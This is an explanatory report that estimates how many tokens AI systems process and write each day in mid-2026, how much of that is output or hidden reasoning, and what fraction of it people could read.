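# How Much AI Output Could People Read? Token Volumes Compared with Human Reading Capacity

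## What is being compared?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, take in and produce text. The companies that run them count both the input and the output in units called tokens, and token counts have become a standard way to report how much people use AI. The totals are now hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. A person reading at an ordinary pace can read about 152,000 tokens in a full working day.

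The gap between AI output and human reading capacity matters for oversight, because people can't check text they don't have time to read. Its size depends on what counts as AI output, who does the reading, and how many hours a day they can spend on it.

### Tokens

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. It can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark (OpenAI, *Understanding and counting tokens*). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. A program finds the two pieces that most often occur side by side in a large body of text, merges them into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. Common words end up as one token and rare words split into several. For example, "trumpet" is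 one token, but "flugelhorn" splits into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn" (Cook, 2025, *The difference between tokens and words*).

Some tokens don't represent text. Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that Gemini models also turn images and other files into tokens, in both input and output. A company-wide total can therefore include many tokens that nobody would read in the ordinary sense.

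Companies usually report *processed tokens*, which include everything a model takes in and everything it produces. *Output tokens* are only the ones it produces. The two totals can differ greatly. Someone who asks for a summary of a 50,000-word contract sends in about 67,000 tokens and gets back a few hundred. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, calls tools and rereads its own record as it works, so the same text is added to the processed total each time the model rereads it.

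It is easy to confuse tokens generated with tokens processed. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, does so in passing. It compares an estimate of OpenAI's output with "35 trillion tokens per day generated by Google's AI models", but the Google disclosure behind that number counts tokens processed.

Output also includes *reasoning tokens*, which a model produces while it works towards an answer. OpenAI leaves them out of the answer text but bills for them as output. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives an example request with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. The other 162 include the answer, so 86% of the output was hidden. This request counts as 1,261 tokens if input and output are both included, 1,186 if only output is counted, and 162 if reasoning is also excluded. Harder problems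 can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text.

### From tokens to words

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* gives a range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens.

Roberts and colleagues tested the rule on ten tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and called it an oversimplification. For the 5,000 most frequent English words, the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini averaged well above 0.75 words per token. For the 10,000 most frequent, those of DeepSeek and Mistral came closer to 0.6. For words drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, the ratio fell to between 0.35 and 0.45. Real prose would score higher than these random words because it relies heavily on a few hundred very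 common ones. But tests on single words leave out punctuation, which also uses tokens and so lowers the ratio. For English prose, 0.75 is a reasonable middle value, though it could easily be off by 20% either way.

The rule is less accurate for computer code and languages other than English. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a comparison of 80 language models, lists how many bytes of text each token covers. In plain English text, a byte is one character.

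| Kind of text | Median bytes per token | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| News | 4.60 | 3.99–4.83 |
| English fiction | 4.31 | 3.76–4.50 |
| English encyclopedia | 4.17 | 3.59–4.46 |
| Python code | 3.69 | 2.96–4.04 |
| C++ code | 3.36 | 2.72–3.73 |
| Non-English encyclopedia | 3.38 | 1.88–4.17 |

Based on the medians, a page of C++ takes about 28% more tokens than a page of fiction with the same number of characters. The spread is by far the widest in the non-English row, where the least efficient tokenizer needs more than twice as many tokens as the most efficient one. That row also makes many languages look more efficiently tokenized than they are, because a Russian letter usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character three.

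The number of words per token also shifts when a company changes its tokenizer. Anthropic said that the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 would produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before for the same input. The programmer Simon Willison ran one long set of instructions through both versions and got 7,335 tokens with the new one and 5,039 with the old, a factor of 1.46. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Willison quotes Anthropic's figure of about 30% more tokens than its predecessor for the same text. With that increase, a text that averaged 0.75 words per token would average 0.58. Reported token totals can therefore rise even when the number of words stays the same.

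Reading speed converts in the same way. Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, the average in a 2019 review of reading studies by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. At 0.75 words per token:

$$\frac{238}{0.75} \approx 317 \text{ tokens a minute} \approx 19{,}000 \text{ an hour} \approx 152{,}000 \text{ in eight hours}$$

Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, makes the same conversion with 1.33 tokens per word and gets 316 a minute.

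A *reader-day* is what one person reads in eight hours at average speed, about 152,000 tokens or 114,000 words of English. With Google's range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, it would be between 143,000 and 190,000 tokens. The unit is generous, because hardly anyone reads for eight hours without a break. Eliav estimates that a person takes in only 1,800 tokens at one sitting, assuming about five minutes of reading on a single document. Eliav acknowledges that the five minutes is a modelling guess, but the gap between 1,800 and 152,000 tokens gives some idea of how demanding a reader-day would be.

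### The readable fraction

The share of AI output that people could read is their reading capacity divided by the output:

$$f = \frac{N \times h \times s}{T \times q}$$

Here *N* is the number of readers, *h* the hours each reads per day, and *s* the tokens each reads per hour, about 19,000 for English prose. *T* is the number of tokens AI systems process per day, and *q* is the share of those tokens that is output. When capacity exceeds output, *f* is capped at 100%. If output grows faster than capacity, *f* shrinks, and its *halving time* is how long it takes to fall by half.

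In this formula, "read" means only that one person looks at each token once, at a speed that allows ordinary understanding. Finding the errors in a text or a program takes longer, so calculating how much people could check requires replacing *s* with a slower *checking speed*. The formula also assumes that no two people read the same page and that readers have access to all of the output, including hidden reasoning. So *f* is an upper limit on what people could read and doesn't measure how much they actually read.

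If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 30% more tokens, *T* rises by 30%, but so does *s*, because a reader still covers the same number of words in an hour. Anyone who updates *T* but leaves *s* at 19,000 will get a fraction about 23% too low.

That is a small error next to the choice of readers. Suppose, for the sake of a round number, that AI systems produce 100 trillion output tokens a day. "Could be read" might then mean any of the following:

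- *By all literate adults, if they did nothing else with their working day.* Each billion of them could read 152 trillion tokens in eight hours, so the first billion would already be more than enough, and *f* is 100%.
- *By the people whose work is reviewing*, such as editors, auditors and programmers who check other programmers' code. A million of them, reading for eight hours each, could cover 0.15%.
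- *By people in the time they now spend reading.* If a billion people gave a quarter of an hour each, and gave all of it to AI output, they could cover a little under 5%.

The head counts and the 15 minutes are placeholders, but the first and second meanings differ by a factor of more than 600, which is too large for a more accurate words-per-token ratio to eliminate. Saying that people can or can't read what AI writes therefore means little unless we specify which readers we mean.

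### Earlier comparisons measured something else

People have compared AI output with human capacities before, but mostly with how much humans say. The best-known case is a February 2024 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprinted in the AI research newsletter Interconnects (2025). Altman wrote that "openai now generates about 100 billion words per day", while all people on Earth generate about 100 trillion. He was seeking money for chips at the time, and Telangana Today's *OpenAI generates 100 billion daily words, says Sam Altman* (2024) reports the remark that closing the gap would require more chips.

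On those figures, OpenAI's models produced a thousandth as many words as humanity did. The human total is 12,500 words per person, which is plausible for a day's talk. OpenAI's hundred billion words are 133 billion tokens, or about 875,000 reader-days. In early 2024, that many people reading full time could have read everything its models wrote.

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) calculate token use per person in *Photons = Tokens*. They put worldwide use in mid-2024 at about a trillion tokens a day, but warn that some providers count only output while others count everything processed. That is 125 tokens, or 94 words, per person per day, compared with the roughly 16,000 words the average person speaks. They also estimate that US electricity could support 225,000 tokens per person per day by 2028, using the highest official projection for AI's power use and assuming no gain in efficiency.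 They call this "a novel per day". Reading it would take nearly twelve hours at average speed, so at that volume people could not keep up even if they read all day. However, the figure is a limit set by power supply, and it assumes that all the electricity goes to running models rather than training them.

Altman returned to the subject as volumes grew. In August 2025, Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported his prediction that ChatGPT would at some point "say more words a day than all humans say". By December he was talking about roughly 10 trillion tokens a day at a single AI company, and about companies whose models would one day produce a hundred times as much as humanity.

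The writer Alan D. Thompson (2026) projected that by June 2026 all AI models together would produce more tokens each day than the roughly 176 trillion that people speak and write. The human total assumes that each of 8.3 billion people speaks 13,000 words a day and types or handwrites another 3,000, at 1.33 tokens per word. This total is uncertain. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026), an earlier version of the page from the same month, used 20,000 words per person and got 213 trillion tokens.

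The AI side rests on more guesswork. Thompson collects what companies have disclosed, estimates the rest from revenue or hardware, and assumes that a quarter of the tokens are output wherever a company gives only a processed total. Thompson then assumes tenfold growth each year. The projection of 600 trillion output tokens a day for 2026 implies about 60 trillion at the end of 2025, and at that growth rate output would pass 176 trillion in mid-June. The June date depends on growth staying close to tenfold, since fivefold growth would delay the crossing to early September and threefold growth to the last days of December. The output share is doubtful too. Thompson says that a quarter is typical of chat and that agents and coding tools take in proportionally more, which would make the true output smaller and the crossing later. Thompson last updated the page in May 2026, so it doesn't confirm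 that the crossing took place.

AI output can also be compared with human thought. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 80 million "digital workers". Epoch AI does not trust that number, because a token from a model may not accomplish as much as a token's worth of human thought, or may accomplish more. A second method, based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people a known time, gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Reading those 19 trillion tokens would take 125 million people a full day.

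Bits per second are a third common unit. Across many kinds of task, people seem to process at most about 50 bits a second, or roughly 500 gigabits a second for all of humanity. If the leading models together write 10 million tokens a second, at about 10 bits each, their maximum is 100 megabits a second, a five-thousandth of the human total. Comparing two upper bounds is not very informative, and 10 million tokens a second is under a trillion a day, far below recent volumes.

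None of these yardsticks is a limit on how much people can read. People read faster than they talk, and they talk for only a small part of the day. At Thompson's figure of 16,000 words per person, each person's words would take 67 minutes to read. When a day's AI output equals everything people say and write that day, the world's population could in principle read all of it in a little over an hour, if everyone could read and each person took a different share. A million full-time reviewers could read less than a thousandth of it that day.

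## How many tokens do AI systems process each day?

In mid-2026, AI systems worldwide processed about 550 trillion tokens a day, though the true number could be as low as 300 trillion or as high as 1,000 trillion. Nobody measures all AI use worldwide, so any total has to combine company announcements with Chinese official figures. These come from different months, cover different things and partly overlap.

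### What companies disclose

Google's figure has the widest scope, covering all of the company's products. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, or about 105 trillion a day. The total presumably includes the AI summaries in search results, which have over 2.5 billion monthly users, and the images and videos that Google's models generate.

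Google also publishes a narrower figure for its APIs, the connections through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. In May they handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, roughly a quarter of the company's total. The latest figure, for late October, is nearly 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is 44% of the May total for all products, but the total has almost certainly grown since then, which would make the APIs' current share smaller.

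On 31 March 2026, OpenAI wrote that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, as the technology news site The Stack reported. That is about 22 trillion tokens a day. The figure excludes ChatGPT, which had over 900 million weekly users at the time.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has reported the largest number of any single company. Its Doubao model reached 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TMTPOST's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026), which quotes the president of ByteDance's cloud business. Much of this isn't text. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, attributes Doubao's volume mainly to AI-generated video and says a single video can use tens of millions of tokens.

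Microsoft's figures are old or indirect. Yang cites over 500 trillion tokens for the first half of 2025, which is under 3 trillion a day. The investor Tunguz reports a later statement that more than 250 Microsoft customers were each on course to process over a trillion tokens in a year. That implies at least 0.7 trillion a day, but the actual total could be far higher. In May, Google had 375 cloud customers above the same threshold, which implies at least 1 trillion a day, but its APIs were processing 27 trillion.

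Developers can also reach models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to the company that runs the chosen model. According to Yang, it handled 27 trillion tokens in the week from 30 March to 5 April 2026, or just under 4 trillion a day.

| Source | Tokens a day | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 105 trillion | May 2026 | Everything its models process |
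| Google, APIs | 46 trillion | October 2026 | Customers' direct use of its models |
| OpenAI, APIs | 22 trillion | March 2026 | Developers and businesses, without ChatGPT |
| ByteDance | 180 trillion | June 2026 | The Doubao model, including video |
| Microsoft | under 3 trillion | First half of 2025 | A half-year total, averaged |
| OpenRouter | 4 trillion | April 2026 | Requests passed on to other companies |

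### China's two official figures

Two Chinese institutes have published national totals for June 2026, and one total is nearly three times the other. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, reported more than 175 trillion tokens a day, according to IT Home's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026). CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported about 500 trillion, according to JRJ's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). The two reports came out eight days apart in late October. The choice between these two figures changes a world total more than any other single decision.

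Chinese sources use "token calls" and "token consumption" to mean the number of tokens that models process, not the number of requests. The wording doesn't explain the gap between the two figures, because People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) uses "calls" for the 500 trillion and IT Home uses it for the 175 trillion. The 500 trillion figure measures total processing by models, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

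Guancha's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), a commentary from outside both institutes, gives the clearest explanation of the gap. It describes the 175 trillion figure as the officially monitored core and the 500 trillion figure as a broader estimate that covers more of the industry. It doesn't specify which parts the broader estimate adds or how they were measured.

A difference in scope could easily be this large. Economic Information Daily's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026) gives a figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for all of China in March, and a CAICT estimate of about 2,000 trillion tokens for business use of public clouds in the entire first quarter. The second figure averages about 22 trillion a day, less than a sixth of the first.

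CCID's 175 trillion looks like the next point in an older official series. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports that the head of China's National Data Administration gave figures of 100 trillion a day for the end of 2025 and 140 trillion for March 2026. A further increase of 35 trillion by June would be about the same pace of growth. CAICT also used this series until the summer. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) cites CAICT's deputy head giving the 140 trillion figure in a television preview published on 18 July. The 500 trillion figure had appeared in the press by late August.

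However, 175 trillion is too low to be a complete national total, because ByteDance alone reported 180 trillion for the same month. Some of that may come from users outside China, or from ByteDance's own apps if CCID doesn't monitor them. Even so, the 175 trillion can't include everything ByteDance reported, let alone the traffic of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other companies.

The 500 trillion figure implies that token use outside ByteDance grew sixteenfold in about three months, which isn't believable. If ByteDance accounts for 180 trillion, the rest of China accounts for 320 trillion. In early spring, when Doubao was at 120 trillion and the national figure was 140 trillion, the rest of China accounted for only about 20 trillion. CAICT must therefore be including traffic that the older series missed.

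A broader scope may not fully explain CAICT's higher figure, because traffic outside the monitored core would have had to grow thirteenfold in six months. According to JRJ's item, which is labelled as AI-generated from third-party data, June's level was nearly four times that of December 2025. This puts CAICT's December figure at a little over 125 trillion, compared with 100 trillion in the official series. The broader scope would then have added about 25 trillion in December and 325 trillion in June. That growth could have happened if a great many companies started running agents on their own servers, but CAICT may also have changed its method between the two months.

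Later reports repeat the 500 trillion figure without checking it. People's Daily used it in September in an article about an industry ministry plan. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) quoted it from state television on 17 November as the latest data, although it is the same round number as in June. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) spoke in July of several hundred trillion tokens a day, which fits 500 trillion better than 175 trillion but is too vague to settle which is right. The consultancy iiMedia Research forecasts that China will use about 112 quadrillion tokens in 2026, an average of 306 trillion a day, which falls between the two figures.

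For a world total, ByteDance's 180 trillion is a better minimum for China than CCID's figure, and CAICT's 500 trillion can serve as the maximum. A compromise central value is 300 trillion, the geometric mean of the two, which is the same factor above the minimum as it is below the maximum. Using it means assuming that the rest of China's AI industry processes about two thirds as many tokens as ByteDance.

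### Do token counts measure anything useful?

Companies now announce token totals much as they announce user numbers, and some analysts think this is a mistake. Sun (2026), in *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标*, a report for the research firm Gartner, argues that token consumption is a misleading sign of market leadership because it doesn't show business value, efficiency or sustainability. Yang adds that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested giving engineers token budgets worth half their salaries. If managers then judge engineers by how much of the budget they use, wasteful workflows start to look productive. In Yang's most extreme example, shopping bots haggle with each other and use large numbers of tokens without a real business result.

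Token counts also depend heavily on the task. Guancha puts an everyday question at about 1,000 tokens, a coding agent that runs for a day at 7 million, and a 90-second episode of AI-generated drama at 5 to 10 million. One episode therefore uses as many tokens as 5,000 to 10,000 questions. A country could double its token count by making more videos, even if its number of AI users stayed the same.

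This has led to the complaint that tokens measure computing effort more than use. They don't measure computing effort very well either, since a small model needs far less computation per token than a large one. Prices give only a rough idea of the differences in computation, because they also reflect profit margins and subsidies. According to JRJ, CAICT's report puts the average price of Chinese model services in 2026 at 13.46 yuan and that of typical foreign models at about 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times as much for the same unit. On OpenRouter in September, Chinese models processed 65% of the tokens but received 30% of developers' spending, according to Guancha.

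These criticisms seriously weaken claims about adoption or about which country leads in AI, but they matter less for the question of how much AI output people could read. Pointless text takes as long to read as valuable text, so the total should include the messages of two haggling bots as well as legal memos. It should also include any unneeded reports that token budgets encourage people to generate.

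The objection does show that a token total doesn't measure an amount of text. Video and agents' rereading both inflate processed totals, so the share that is newly written text has to be estimated separately. Published totals may also tend to be high, because a company that advertises its token count has a reason to choose the broadest scope it can defend.

### Adding up a world total

Adding up the published figures would count many tokens twice. The sum would be 838 trillion: Google's 105 trillion, the 27 trillion that went through its APIs in May, OpenAI's 22 trillion, ByteDance's 180 trillion, CAICT's 500 trillion for China and OpenRouter's 4 trillion. But Google's total already includes its API traffic, the Chinese total already includes ByteDance's tokens (apart from any use abroad), and OpenRouter sends its requests to companies that also count them. Without these three figures, the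 sum is 627 trillion, so double counting inflates the total by about a third.

Other overlaps are harder to remove. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and OpenAI's figure of 15 billion tokens a minute may or may not include those requests. Large customers also have their own token counts. Pichai said in May that top companies were processing about 1 trillion tokens a day, but any tokens they buy from Google, OpenAI or another provider are already in that provider's total. The safest rule is to count each token once, at the company that runs the model, and leave out routers, resellers and customers.

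The published figures also miss a good deal:

- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI's API figure doesn't cover the most widely used chatbot.
- **Other large providers.** Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and xAI aren't in any of the figures above, and Microsoft is there only with an old number.
- **Private servers.** Companies can download a model and run it on their own machines. Yang describes a rapid shift to this among Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government bodies, and notes that public rankings of token usage don't show it.
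- **Phones and laptops.** People had downloaded Google's small Gemma models over 900 million times by July, as Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said. Even if every download were a device that processed 10,000 tokens a day, or about ten everyday questions, this would add only 9 trillion.
- **The laboratories' internal use.** Google's own developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, up from half a trillion in March. It is unclear whether the 3.2 quadrillion a month includes them. Laboratories also have models write large amounts of text during training, which product totals would normally leave out.

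Only the phones look small enough to ignore. The other gaps need an allowance, and the allowances are guesses. In trillions of tokens a day for mid-2026:

| Component | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| China | 180 | 300 | 500 |
| OpenAI | 22 | 60 | 100 |
| Other companies outside China | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| Private servers, devices and internal use | 0 | 25 | 150 |
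| **Total** | **307** | **550** | **1,005** |

The low column includes only token volumes that companies have disclosed. ByteDance is the only Chinese company included, OpenAI's figure covers only its API, and companies without a disclosed figure are counted as zero. The real total was almost certainly higher, because adding ChatGPT alone would raise it.

OpenAI's central value starts from the 22 trillion tokens its APIs processed each day in March. Google's API traffic grew by somewhat more than a third between its first-quarter and second-quarter reports, and similar growth would have brought OpenAI's to about 30 trillion by June. The central value includes another 30 trillion for ChatGPT, on the assumption that it processes about as many tokens as the APIs. The high value draws on Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 outputs 19 trillion tokens a day. If a quarter of processed tokens are output,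 as Thompson assumes, GPT-5 would process 76 trillion a day. Rounding up to 100 trillion leaves some room for growth and for other models.

The allowance for other companies outside China is based on less evidence. In the central column, all of them together are assumed to process as much as OpenAI, and in the high column, 1.5 times OpenAI's high value. The last row has even less support, since its only measured number is Google's 3 trillion for internal developer tools. The high column may also count some servers twice, because CAICT's 500 trillion could already include private servers in China.

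About 120 trillion of the central figure of 550 trillion tokens a day is not based on any disclosure. Another 120 trillion is the part of the Chinese estimate above what ByteDance reported. Together these amounts make up over 40% of the central figure, so 400 or 700 trillion would be about as easy to defend. China accounts for 320 trillion of the roughly 700 trillion difference between the low and high totals. The range would narrow more if CCID and CAICT published what their counts include than if any American company made a new announcement.

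Adding the rows also ignores the differences between companies' tokenizers, but that error is small compared with the gap between the two Chinese figures.

Thompson projects 176 trillion output tokens a day for mid-June 2026. If output is again assumed to be a quarter of all tokens processed, that implies about 700 trillion processed a day, which is above the central estimate but well within the range. This is a rough check on the estimate, and only partly independent of it, because Thompson also relies on company disclosures.

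Volumes have kept rising since June. Google's API traffic grew by 40% in the three months to late October, according to Rijo. If the rest of the world's AI use grew at the same rate, the central estimate would have reached about 770 trillion tokens a day by then. But Google's API customers are not a typical sample, and the latest published figures are from June for China and May for Google as a whole. The main figures can therefore be compared only up to mid-2026. The estimates for mid-2026 are about 300 trillion tokens a day (low), 550 trillion (central) and 1,000 trillion (high).

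## How much of that volume is text written by a model?

Models probably wrote about a tenth of the 550 trillion tokens that AI systems processed each day in mid-2026. Most of the rest was input, and much of that input was the same text sent to a model repeatedly. Companies rarely publish the split between input and output, so estimates rely on studies of particular services and groups of users. In those studies, the output share ranges from about 0.1% for one company's coding agent to 86% for single reasoning problems.

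### One agent task, step by step

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time an agent takes a step, its software sends the model the whole record so far: the standing instructions, the user's request, and every earlier action and its result. The model writes something short, usually a command to open a file or run a test. The software carries out the command and adds both it and the result to the record. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with eight models on 500 real software problems. On average, one agent task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

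Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, in *TraceLab*, give realistic sizes for the steps. They recorded about 357,000 steps by 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The median step added 875 new tokens of input, and the median output was 214 tokens. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and runs for ten steps of that size:

| Step | Tokens sent to the model | Tokens the model writes | Processed so far |
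|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 214 | 10,214 |
| 2 | 11,089 | 214 | 21,517 |
| 3 | 12,178 | 214 | 33,909 |
| 10 | 19,801 | 214 | 151,145 |

By the end, the model has processed 151,145 tokens and written 2,140 of them, or 1.4%. Without repeats, the text is only about 20,000 tokens long. The total counts the first 10,000 of those ten times.

With a starting record of *A* tokens and *d* tokens added per step (here 1,089), the input over *n* steps is:

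$$nA + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also points out. A hundred steps would produce ten times as much output as ten steps but need 43 times as much input, and the output share would fall to 0.3%. Agents slow this growth by replacing the older part of a record with a summary when the record nears the model's limit. That happened in about one in ten of the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected.

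Most real steps start with far more than 10,000 tokens of history. In the median step in *TraceLab*, the model reread 119,000. Ten steps starting from a history that long would take in about 1.25 million input tokens to produce the same 2,140 output tokens, an output share of 0.17%.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) tracked one engineer's use of Claude Code for ten weeks. The history that the model reread at each turn grew from an average of 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last tenth, while the output per turn hardly changed. Tasks labelled as "understanding" used a median of 182,000 tokens, although nearly three quarters of them involved no tools.

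### Measured and assumed ratios

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of coding agents, covers 3.2 million American users of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot during the first week of June 2026. The median call to a model had 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output. On average, a user's request set off 6.6 calls, which together took in 582,500 tokens and produced 4,000, so output was 0.7% of the total. About three quarters of the input was conversation history and tool messages. The output counts leave out reasoning tokens, so the true share is somewhat higher. But the paper's output total for the whole week is too small to match these averages, and would put the share below 0.1%.

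Output shares in smaller studies are of the same order of magnitude. Output made up 0.34% of the tokens in *TraceLab* and 0.37% of those in the engineer's ten weeks. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 15.31 billion input tokens and 20.2 million output tokens for one company's use of Claude Code, so output was 0.13% of the total. Flowstate's *Observations on AI agent token consumption* covers the benchmark tasks in the study by Bai and colleagues. It gives ratios of about 153 input tokens per output token for agents, 1.33 for chats about code and 0.16 for single reasoning problems, where models wrote 86% of the tokens.

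All of the agent figures count cached tokens. When a model has already processed a record, the service can store the result in a cache and reuse it at about a tenth of the usual price. Nearly 95% of the tokens in the engineer's trace were reread from the cache. If a company left cached tokens out of its published total, the output share for the same work would be 7% in that trace and in *TraceLab*, and nearly 10% for Copilot. Companies don't say whether the tokens they report as "processed" include cached ones, and for agents, leaving them out raises the output share by a factor of 14 to 22.

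Coding agents are only part of AI use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more of it, using data on more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The researchers had records of billions of requests over about two years, including the length of each prompt and reply but not the text. OpenRouter used an automatic classifier to sort about 0.25% of the requests by topic.

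Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average reply, including reasoning, from about 150 to 400. Because prompts grew faster than replies, the output share fell from 9% to 6%. Most of the growth in prompts came from programming, where requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens. Programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. The study's main weakness here is that OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, and its traffic excludes the main consumer chatbots and Google's search summaries.

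Other estimates assume a ratio of input to output tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses 8:1 for general use, 25:1 for typical coding agents and 128:1 for agents with long records. The 8:1 ratio comes partly from the OpenRouter study, but Epoch AI gives the study's average reply as about 800 tokens, twice the figure in the study. Epoch AI then rounded the input up to 8,000 tokens and the reply up to 1,000, a common setting in hardware tests. The study's figures would give a ratio of 15:1.

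Thompson's 3:1 ratio has weaker support. One argument for it rests on dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's models *generated* by the total that Google's models *processed*, which gives an output share of 23%. Since the two numbers come from different companies, the result isn't the output share of either.

| Source | Kind of use | Input per output token | Output share |
|---|---|---|---|
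| *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* | Claude Code, one company | 758 | 0.13% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | 294 | 0.34% |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | Claude Code, one engineer | 273 | 0.37% |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, average request | 146 | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI (assumed) | Agents with long records | 128 | 0.8% |
| Epoch AI (assumed) | Typical coding agents | 25 | 3.8% |
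| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter, late 2025 | 15 | 6% |
| Epoch AI (assumed) | General use | 8 | 11% |
| Thompson (assumed) | All use | 3 | 25% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chats about code | 1.33 | 43% |

The measured ratios of input to output for agents are far higher than the 25:1 that Epoch AI assumes for typical coding work. Epoch AI notes that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month and, at 25:1, estimates output at about a million tokens per employee per day. That would be about six reader-days. At the share measured in *TraceLab*, daily output per employee would be about 80,000 tokens, or half a reader-day.

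### What the output consists of

Hidden reasoning is probably the largest part. In the Codex sessions of *TraceLab*, it made up 36.8 million of 90.1 million output tokens, or 41%. The share can be much higher when a hard question has a short answer. It was 86% in OpenAI's example request. Thompson estimates that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query as models that answer directly. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) explains that Anthropic, like OpenAI, charges for this text without showing it. The session logs on a developer's own computer contain it only in encrypted form.

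Much of the remaining output from agents consists of instructions to other programs, though these are ordinary text that a person could read. The average Copilot session had 40.6 model calls and 43.6 tool calls, or about one tool call for each model call.

Agents also write to each other. The agent in the engineer's trace handed 123 subtasks to subagents, which are separate instances with their own records. The main log included only the last internal call of each subagent, omitting about nine tenths of the tokens the subagents used.

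Code is another large part, and some of it is repetition. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* compares Claude Opus with GLM, an open model that the company ran on its own servers. Claude produced four times as many output tokens for a comparable amount of finished code. The paper attributes the difference to long reasoning and to rewriting whole files repeatedly. Output token counts therefore overestimate how much *different* text models write, though by much less than processed token counts do.

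The output estimates below cover only text and code, because people don't read images, audio or video, and checking them is a different kind of work. If most of the 180 trillion tokens a day that ByteDance reports for Doubao are generated video, video alone accounts for more than 90 trillion output tokens a day. Removing 90 trillion from the processed total as well would lower the central estimate by about a sixth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the output share.

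### Text addressed to a person

The amount of text that models write for someone to read is roughly the number of chat messages multiplied by the average length of a reply. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day to ChatGPT in July 2025, when over half a billion people used its tools, or about five messages a day per user. A year later the company had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user still sent about five messages a day, the total was about 5 billion a day.

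Reply length is less certain. Liu and colleagues cite a median of 105 output tokens from an earlier study of text requests, and the OpenRouter average is about 400, including reasoning. If each reply averaged 300 visible tokens, or 225 words, ChatGPT would write 1.5 trillion tokens a day for its users.

Google's Gemini app has also passed a billion users, and there are many other chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Tripling the ChatGPT figure to allow for all of these gives about 5 trillion tokens a day. The estimate would fall to 1 trillion with replies of 100 tokens and a factor of two, or rise to 10 trillion with replies of 400 tokens and a factor of five.

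Epoch AI made a much higher estimate of ChatGPT's output in 2025. It assumed about 4 billion messages a day averaging 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens a day. But 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, far longer than an ordinary chat reply. The assumption is more believable if most of those tokens are hidden reasoning, and in that case it is compatible with a much lower estimate of the text addressed to users.

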